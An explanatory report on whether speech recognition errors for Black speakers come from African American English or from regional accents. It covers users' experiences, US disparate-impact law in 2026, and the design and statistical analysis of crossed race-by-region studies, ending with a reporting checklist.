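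The word "racial" matters less if accent bias counts as a wrong in its own right. Lin and colleagues define social bias as unfair discrimination based on characteristics such as race, gender, accent or ability, and list high error rates for AAE speakers and for regional dialects under the same kind of harm. By their definition, a white Southerner can complain of bias without calling it racial. The distinction still matters because developers have to decide whose speech to collect first, and US employment law prohibits discrimination based on race but not region.

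### Should developers collect regional speech or AAE?

In the example above, suppose developers could afford to remove only one of the two problems.

| Improvement | Average WER, Black speakers | Average WER, white speakers | Total gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 16.5% | 6.5 |
| Train on Southern accents until they cause no extra errors | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| Train on AAE until it causes no extra errors | 18% | 16.5% | 1.5 |

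Collecting AAE narrows the racial gap much more than collecting Southern speech does. But if one user in eight is Black, collecting Southern speech lowers the average error rate across all users by 1.7 points, compared with 0.6 points for AAE. A company that wants the lowest average would therefore collect Southern speech, even though AAE adds twice as many errors per speaker as Southern speech does.

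The same problem arises when companies train on recordings of their own customers. Suppose 5% of customers speak AAE. Then 10,000 hours of representative recordings would contain about 500 hours of AAE, and less if AAE speakers have stopped using the product. Markl and McNulty argue that training data needs to be balanced between groups, not merely representative. They also point out that smartphone ownership and home broadband vary with income, so even a representative sample of users can leave out many people a company might want to serve.

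Real dialects overlap more than those in the example, so AAE recordings from the South could also help some white Southerners. Partly for this reason, Wassink used the same list of pronunciation features for all four ethnic groups in Washington State. If a recognizer makes errors on the same feature for several groups, fixing those errors helps all of them. The team planned a pronunciation model based on 15 such features. This approach doesn't require deciding whether a feature is regional or ethnic, but it can't fix errors from features nobody has listed.

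Mengesha and colleagues recommend collecting AAE from people of different regions, genders, ages and social classes. They also recommend finding out how African American users want their speech written down, which more recordings can't show. Someone who dictates "she happy" may want exactly those words in a text message to a friend but "she's happy" in an email to an employer.

Volunteer projects don't always record the information needed to measure these error gaps. When Markl and McNulty examined Mozilla's Common Voice, its accent labels for English included "Scottish English" but only a very broad "US English", with no option for AAE. The project didn't record race either, so developers couldn't have used its labels to look for regional or ethnic gaps within the United States. Mozilla was working on a new accent policy at the time.

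Somebody also has to pay for new speech collections. Markl and McNulty suggest treating them as public infrastructure, and cite Iceland and Estonia, whose governments have overseen the development of open speech technology for their languages. About 75% of the people in Liang and Wassink's survey were willing to provide voice samples, but in Atlanta the figure was only 62%. One Atlanta participant was willing but insisted on being paid. Without payment, the people who get the worst service would be working for free to improve it.

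### What errors do to users

Word error rate counts every error equally, but users don't experience all errors the same way. In Liang and Wassink's survey, the share of participants who reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion as a difficulty with voice technology ranged from 44% in Atlanta to 72% in Tucson, where most participants were Native American. When a system failed, 83% repeated themselves. One participant in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

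Many participants knew that the technology was at fault and still blamed themselves. A participant in Tucson reported always wondering "what am I doing wrong" but also said the failures weren't the user's fault. An error rate can't measure this self-blame, and a user who needs three attempts to get the right text has still lost time and effort.

The diary study by Mengesha and colleagues found similar reactions. Of the 30 participants, 28 said they had changed how they spoke to get better results. The researchers chose only people who already believed that the way they spoke caused errors, so that proportion doesn't apply to all African Americans. Fifteen of the 28 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology didn't understand people of their racial group, while eight strongly disagreed.

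The participants didn't necessarily separate race from region. When errors occurred, six thought about their race and six about where they were from. A young woman from Garland, Texas, said she spoke in a certain way "because of my race and location". These accounts suggest that asking whether an error was "really" racial or regional may make little sense to the person it happened to. They don't show which features caused the errors, since users can't see inside the software.

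Neither study compared these participants with white speakers of a regional dialect, so neither can show that the same error rate does more harm to Black users. It might, because someone whose teachers and employers have treated AAE as bad English may take an error as another insult. But people also look down on Appalachian accents, and white Appalachians might describe similar feelings. Asking them the same questions would be a simple way to find out.

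### What US law covers

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. Disparate impact fits speech recognition better, because software can produce a racial gap even if no developer or employer intends to discriminate.

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. The company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, and both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, so the Court ruled against the company.

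Education played the same causal role in that case as dialect does in speech recognition. Segregated schools had given Black people a worse education, and the company's education requirement then denied them jobs because of it. The requirement would have looked fair in a comparison of only Black and white applicants who had finished high school, but the Court looked at its effect on all applicants.

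The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a modern disparate-impact case. Suppose an employer uses software to transcribe and score job interviews. An applicant would first have to show that the software causes worse results for Black applicants. The employer could respond that the software is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant could still win by showing that the employer had refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial gap, such as a more accurate transcription system.

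Title VII doesn't cover region or dialect. If a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same Southern accent got equally bad transcripts, the Black applicant could argue that the software disadvantages Black people, but the white applicant would probably have no claim.

Accent cases under Title VII usually rely on its ban on national origin discrimination, because an accent can reveal where a person or their family came from. Speech recognition complicates the employer's usual defence, that the accent seriously interferes with the work. If a warehouse worker's colleagues understand her perfectly but the voice-controlled stock system fails to recognize her speech, the employer could say that her accent interferes with the job, and she could reply that the interference comes from the software.

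Courts have sometimes considered AAE directly. Mengesha and colleagues describe a 1979 case in which a school district in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had wrongly placed 11 Black children in special education because teachers and tests failed to recognise their command of English. The court ordered the district to account for AAE in its teaching. However, the case concerned schools and doesn't make dialect a protected characteristic in employment.

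The federal government has largely turned against disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed parts of its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

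On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the government, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) employment guidelines were unconstitutional. In its view, a disparate impact should lead to liability only when it suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. A Justice Department summary of the opinion adds that employers need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose.

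The opinion would also require applicants to prove that the employer's practice, not "external factors", caused the disparity. In a speech recognition case, an employer might argue that segregation or regional background caused the lower scores. An applicant could answer that AAE lowered scores only because the software mistranscribed it. The speaker's background and the software's errors are part of the same causal chain, so the result could depend on which one a judge regards as the cause.

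The opinion isn't a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private lawsuits and state-law claims remain possible, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers, and that the EEOC withdrew two older documents on June 30. The agency has since sent a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

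Title VII covers employment, not consumer products, so it doesn't help someone whose own phone keeps misrecognizing their speech. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, might have taken up such a complaint, but it cut back its use of disparate impact in August 2026 (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the agency now considers discrimination cases without evidence of specific intent to be beyond its authority. A company that sells a voice assistant with a large racial gap therefore faces little risk of FTC action unless someone can show that the company meant to discriminate.

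## How can a study separate region from race?

The 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues cannot separate region from race, because all its Black speakers came from the East and all its white speakers came from California. A study can separate the two by recording Black and white speakers in each of several cities. Statisticians call this a crossed design, because every race is paired with every region.

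The table gives invented word error rates to show what four explanations predict.

| Source of the extra errors | Black, South | White, South | Black, elsewhere | White, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern speech, whoever uses it | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AAE, wherever people use it | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Both, adding up | 30% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| A variety of AAE found only in the South | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

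A study that recorded only Black Southerners and white people from elsewhere would find error rates of 20% and 10% under three of the four explanations. If it recorded all four groups, each explanation would produce a different pattern of error rates.

### Choosing and recording the speakers

The researchers would start by choosing at least two or three cities in each region. If Atlanta were the only Southern city, they couldn't tell the effect of Southern speech from something peculiar to Atlanta. They would also need participants who grew up locally, since someone who moved to Atlanta from Boston at 30 may not have a Southern accent. In a few places, they would need to recruit from a neighbouring town too. Princeville is almost entirely Black, so the white participants might have to come from Tarboro, across the river.

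Next, they would recruit the same mix of class, age and gender for each race in each city, so that none of these could explain a gap. They would need to match combinations of these factors, not just each factor separately. Suppose the Black participants are young men and older women, and the white participants are young women and older men. Both groups are half male and half young, but if a system does worst on young men, it will still show a racial gap. Herron and colleagues criticise the 2020 study for not considering such combinations of age and gender.

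Herron and colleagues also suggest checking for poor balance by comparing error rates between middle-aged groups. Voices change little in middle age, so a large difference probably means the groups differ in some other way. In Fair-Speech, people aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than every other age group, but the difference vanished when Herron and colleagues compared people who were alike in other respects.

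One team would then record everyone with the same equipment, at the same distance from the microphone and in similar rooms. The team should record both races on each visit to a city. If it recorded all the Black participants in spring and all the white participants in autumn, a microphone that broke in summer could create a gap in error rates.

The choice of interviewer is harder. If one white interviewer interviews everyone, the Black participants may use less AAE than usual, as Foxy Boston did. If each participant gets an interviewer of their own race, differences between the interviewers could affect the comparison. The researchers could avoid both problems by having every participant talk to a Black interviewer and a white interviewer, in random order.

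Each participant would also read a fixed text aloud, which rules out vocabulary and grammar as causes of a gap. But people rarely say "she happy" when the page says "she is happy", so the researchers would need to record conversation to measure the effect of AAE grammar. A gap that appears only in conversation could come from grammar, vocabulary or more casual pronunciation.

The Pacific Northwest English corpus already includes word lists, word games and conversation. Scott and colleagues used about four hours of word lists but left out roughly nine hours of conversation because it lacked the consistent phonetic annotation they needed to analyze individual sounds. Measuring word error rate, however, requires only an accurate transcript.

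The transcribers would follow one set of written rules, including a rule on whether to write "she happy" exactly as spoken. The researchers would assign recordings to transcribers at random, so that a transcriber's habits would not affect one group more than another.

Even this design can't establish that a gap within a city comes from AAE, because Black and white neighbours may differ in other ways that the researchers didn't balance, such as how fast they talk. The design does rule out that the gap arose because the two groups came from different places.

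### A model with race and region

To analyse the results, researchers could extend a regression model from Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*. Veliche and colleagues used the original version to compare groups in Fair-Speech. With region added, it becomes:

log(expected errors) = log(words) + a + b(Black) + c(Southern) + d(Black and Southern) + speaker effect

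Each term in brackets is 1 if the description fits the speaker and 0 if it doesn't. The log(words) term, called an offset, makes the expected number of errors proportional to the number of words. The actual number varies around this expected number, following a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. The speaker effect allows the expected number of errors to differ between people of the same race and region.

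Suppose the four groups have these error rates, which are also invented:

| | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 18% | 12% | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 12% | 8% | 4 |

Because the model works with logarithms, its coefficients become ratios when one takes their exponentials. Leaving aside differences between individual speakers, they would be:

| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
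|---|---|---|
| exp(a) | 0.08 | Error rate for white speakers outside the South |
| exp(b) | 12 / 8 = 1.5 | Black speakers' rate divided by white speakers' rate, outside the South |
| exp(c) | 12 / 8 = 1.5 | Southern rate divided by the rate elsewhere, among white speakers |
| exp(d) | (18 / 12) / (12 / 8) = 1 | Racial ratio in the South divided by the racial ratio elsewhere |

The coefficient b describes the effect of race only for speakers outside the South, though it is easily mistaken for the overall effect. The racial ratio in the South is exp(b + d). In their study of AAE features, Mojarad and Tang avoided this problem by coding each feature as −0.5 or +0.5 instead of 0 or 1, so that each main coefficient is the average effect across both values of the other feature.

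The interaction, d, is zero here because Black speakers have 1.5 times as many errors as white speakers in both regions. But the gap is 6 percentage points in the South and 4 elsewhere. The racial gap can therefore be correctly described as the same in both regions, if measured as a ratio, or as larger in the South, if measured as a difference. Reporting all four error rates avoids this confusion.

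The model should also include an effect for each city. Otherwise, it would treat 100 people from Atlanta as 100 independent pieces of evidence about the South, even though they all share whatever is unusual about Atlanta.

### Choosing what to control for

Liu and colleagues used simulated data to show how much an uncontrolled factor can matter. They generated 5,000 ten-word utterances for each of two groups, with the same underlying error rate of 5% in both. They then added a nuisance factor, which could represent background noise, for example, that raised the error rate by about 11% wherever it occurred.

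When a confounding factor affected 90% of one group's utterances and 10% of the other's, an ordinary comparison of error rates wrongly found a significant difference in 83.3% of 1,000 simulations. Including the factor in the regression reduced this to 5.1%, about the rate expected by chance. This is a best case, because regression can't correct for unmeasured noise, and here the researchers knew exactly which utterances the factor affected. Both groups also had some affected and some unaffected utterances.

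Topic is harder to control for in conversation. In *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, Liu (2026) proposes converting each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content and adding those numbers to the regression. Liu tested this on simulated scores for spoken questions. The speaker's gender had no effect of its own, but 80% of the questions in female voices were hard, compared with 20% of those in male voices. Men's scores were 12% higher than women's in the ordinary comparison, and controlling for content reduced the difference to 0.3% or less.

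This control could cause problems in a study of AAE because a transcript contains grammar as well as subject matter. If the numbers differ between "she happy" and "she's happy", the regression may remove errors caused by AAE grammar from the racial gap. Researchers could instead control for the topic alone, or report the gap with and without the transcript control. Liu and colleagues used a similar control to find the source of a gap. They argue that if a gap remains after controlling for the words, differences in sound contribute substantially to it.

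Liu also suggests modelling the types of error separately. A system can't delete or replace more words than the speaker said, but it can insert any number, so a Poisson distribution suits only the insertions. This distinction could matter for AAE, since adding "is" to "she happy" counts as an insertion.

### Splitting a gap into regional parts

A crossed study usually has equal numbers of speakers from each combination of race and region, so its average gap isn't the gap in the population. With equal numbers from the four groups in the example, the gap would be 15% minus 10%, or 5 percentage points. To estimate the gap in the population, researchers have to weight each region's error rates by the share of each racial group that lives there.

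Suppose 60% of Black speakers and 30% of white speakers are Southern. The averages are then:

Black speakers: (0.6 × 18) + (0.4 × 12) = 15.6%

White speakers: (0.3 × 12) + (0.7 × 8) = 9.2%

The gap is 6.4 points. Part of it exists because more of the Black speakers are Southern, and Southerners have higher error rates. Being Southern adds 6 points for Black speakers and 4 for white speakers, an average of 5. The groups' Southern shares differ by 30 percentage points, so regional composition accounts for:

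0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points

The rest comes from differences between Black and white speakers within each region. The average Southern share of the two groups is 45%, which gives:

(0.45 × 6) + (0.55 × 4) = 4.9 points

Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition. The split depends somewhat on which averages researchers use. Composition would account for 1.2 points if they used only the white speakers' regional difference of 4 points, and 1.8 if they used only the Black speakers' difference of 6 points. The total is 6.4 points either way. Researchers should therefore report their method and give little weight to a difference of a few tenths of a point.

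The 4.9 points include every difference between Black and white speakers in the same region, such as names, speaking speed and local accents, so they aren't necessarily due to AAE. Whether the 1.5 points belong in a measure of racial bias depends on the research question.

### Why more recordings can't replace more speakers

The 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues used 2,141 snippets from each group, but these came from only 73 Black and 42 white speakers, or about 29 and 51 snippets each. Someone whose accent causes errors in one snippet will probably have errors in the next, so a second snippet from the same person adds less information than a snippet from a new person. The results may therefore be less precise than they look from the reported standard errors, a measure of uncertainty due to sampling, which were 0.004 for the Black speakers' average error rate and 0.003 for the white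 speakers'.

A standard formula gives the size of the problem. If each speaker supplies m snippets and the error rates of two snippets from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the standard error should be larger by a factor of:

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Nobody has published ρ for these recordings, but suppose it is 0.3.

| | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 73 | 42 |
| Snippets per speaker | about 29 | about 51 |
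| Reported standard error | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Correction factor | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Corrected standard error | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The 95% confidence interval for the 16-point gap would then be about 13 to 19 points, instead of 15 to 17. The gap would still be far too large to be due to chance, but the correction does not separate region from race.

Recording the same people for longer would hardly have reduced the standard error. Under the same assumptions, even an unlimited number of snippets from these 73 Black speakers would leave it at 0.012. Recording four times as many people would halve it.

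The same reasoning applies to cities. The median error rates in Princeville, Washington and Rochester were 0.38, 0.31 and 0.20. If these were three randomly chosen cities, the standard error of their average would be about 0.05, so they would give only a rough estimate of the error rate for Black speakers across the East.

Ignoring differences between speakers can also produce a false gap. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues gave two groups the same average error rate but let individual speakers vary. With 5,000 utterances from 100 speakers in each group, the ordinary method produced a false gap in up to 42.6% of runs. With the same number of utterances from 500 speakers, it did so in at most 14.9%. A regression that included a speaker effect produced a false gap in about 5% of runs in both cases.

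They found something similar in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Using the ordinary method, they found that men had 14% fewer errors than women in one test set, with 40 speakers, and 34% more in the other, with 33 speakers. These contradictory results were both statistically significant, but neither remained so once the researchers included a speaker effect.

Researchers who prefer simple averages can reduce the problem by calculating each person's error rate and then averaging those rates, as Herron and colleagues recommend. Suppose one person with a WER of 40% supplies 200 recordings, and nine people with a WER of 10% supply 20 each. If the recordings are equally long, the average across recordings is 26%, but the average across people is 13%.

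Herron and colleagues also suggest leaving out people with extreme error rates, because a single unusual speaker can distort the average of a small group. This is risky in a study of dialect. The person with the most errors may have a broken microphone, but may also be the one who uses the most AAE. Researchers should listen to the recording before excluding anyone, and report the results with and without the excluded speakers.

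### How many speakers would a crossed study need?

Under Herron and colleagues' assumptions, a study needs about 35 speakers of each race to detect a 10-point racial gap. In a crossed study, researchers could spread these speakers across the regions, since each region contributes to the average gap.

Testing whether the gap differs between regions takes many more people, because it compares four averages instead of two, each based on only part of the sample. On the same assumptions, detecting a gap that is 10 points larger in the South than elsewhere would take about 280 people, or 70 in each of the four groups. Detecting the 2-point difference in the invented example would take about 7,000. These figures don't allow for differences between cities, so the real numbers would be higher.

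A realistic crossed study could therefore measure the average gap between Black and white speakers from the same places, but it could detect only large regional differences in that gap. It would still be much better than the Washington State comparisons, which had at most four Black speakers.

### Cheaper tests and their weaknesses

Recording hundreds of people in several cities is expensive. Four cheaper kinds of test can each help with part of the problem.

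Researchers could record **the same person in different styles**, for example telling a story to a close friend and then to a stranger. The speaker's voice, home town and microphone stay the same, so none of them can explain a change in the error rate. If the recognizer makes more errors when a Black speaker from Rochester uses more AAE, that supports the ethnic explanation.

People tend to talk faster and less clearly with friends, which raises error rates in any dialect. The study should therefore give white speakers from the same city the same task. If their error rates rise just as much, casual speech is a better explanation than African American English (AAE). A Southerner's regional accent may also become stronger with friends. Many people don't switch between dialects, and asking them to "sound more Black" or "more Southern" would probably produce a caricature.

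Researchers using existing collections could degrade the better recordings until they match the worse ones. For instance, they could add noise and echo to the Californian interviews from the 2020 study and run the systems again. If the white speakers' error rate barely changed, recording quality would be a less likely explanation for the gap.

It is hard to tell when two recordings are equally bad. They can have the same amount of noise but different amounts of echo, and nobody can restore sounds that a worn cassette has lost. The same processing can also affect groups differently, as Lin and colleagues point out about telephone compression and women's voices. This test can't separate region from race anyway, because degrading a Californian's recording doesn't change where the speaker is from.

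**Synthetic voices** would allow much tighter control. Software could produce the same sentence in the same voice twice, once with "time" and once with "tahm". If the software changed nothing else, any difference in errors would come from that vowel. Herron and colleagues recommend synthetic speech because no study of real speakers can completely isolate one characteristic.

Voice-cloning software may weaken the accent that researchers want to test. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial and research systems to clone the voices of 20 people with heavy regional accents in Mandarin and 20 with standard accents. The 67 listeners found the clones easier to understand than the original recordings, and the improvement was larger for the accented speakers. They thought the accented speakers' clones sounded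 less like the originals than the standard speakers' clones did.

If the same happened with AAE or Southern speech, a test using clones would underestimate the errors that real speakers get. However, the accented and standard Mandarin recordings came from different collections, and cloning could have improved the accented ones more if the originals were less clear. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) also warns that synthetic speech may be less intelligible when it reproduces an accent poorly.

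A study can check whether cloning itself affects error rates by cloning some voices without changing any feature and comparing the results with those for the original recordings. However, even a perfect clone represents only one speaker, and *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) cautions that simplified synthetic accents may not capture the diversity of real ones. Synthetic voices are therefore better for testing whether a particular vowel causes errors than for estimating a racial gap.

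Lastly, researchers could **match Black and white speakers on measured dialect**, comparing people who use the same number of AAE features. This tests whether anything besides those features contributes to the gap. But it requires white speakers who use the features, and few use habitual "be". The measurements may also pick up something other than dialect, as could have happened with the AAE classifier that Garg and colleagues trained on recordings from different sources.

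Measurement error can also make speakers look matched on dialect when they are not. Suppose Black speakers in a study really use an average of 10 AAE features per 100 words and white speakers 2, and half the variation in scores within each group is coding error. A Black speaker and a white speaker both score 6. The Black speaker's score is low for the group, partly because the coder probably missed some features, so the best estimate of the true number is 8. The white speaker's score is high for the group, and the best estimate is 4. On average, such pairs differ by four features per 100 words. If each feature added one recognition error, a gap of four errors per 100 words would remain after matching, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that something other than dialect had caused it.

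Mojarad and Tang's two coders often disagreed, so such errors are a realistic concern. It would help to have several people code each recording, and to score features that belong mainly to AAE separately from those that white Southerners also use.

### A reporting checklist

Whichever design researchers use, readers need certain information to judge whether a gap could be regional. A report on a speech recognition gap should include:

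- **Speakers:** the number of people, not just recordings, for each combination of race and city, with their class, age and gender, where they grew up and how the researchers found them.
- **Recordings:** the equipment, setting, interviewer, task and date for each group.
- **Transcripts:** the rules that transcribers followed, including how they wrote AAE grammar.
- **Systems:** the product, version and test date. Researchers who train a system themselves should repeat the training with different random seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues did this, the error rate for Black speakers varied over a range 2.7 times as wide as the usual confidence interval from a single run.
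- **Error rates:** the rate for every combination of race and city, averaged by speaker, with gaps in both percentage points and ratios.
- **Uncertainty:** confidence intervals that account for repeated recordings of the same person and, where possible, for differences between cities.
- **Adjustments:** the gap before and after controlling for each factor, and the reason for treating that factor as a confounder or a mediator.
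- **Exclusions:** how many people and recordings the researchers left out, why, and whether the results change when they put them back.
- **Data:** error counts for each recording with anonymous speaker labels, so that others can repeat the analysis.
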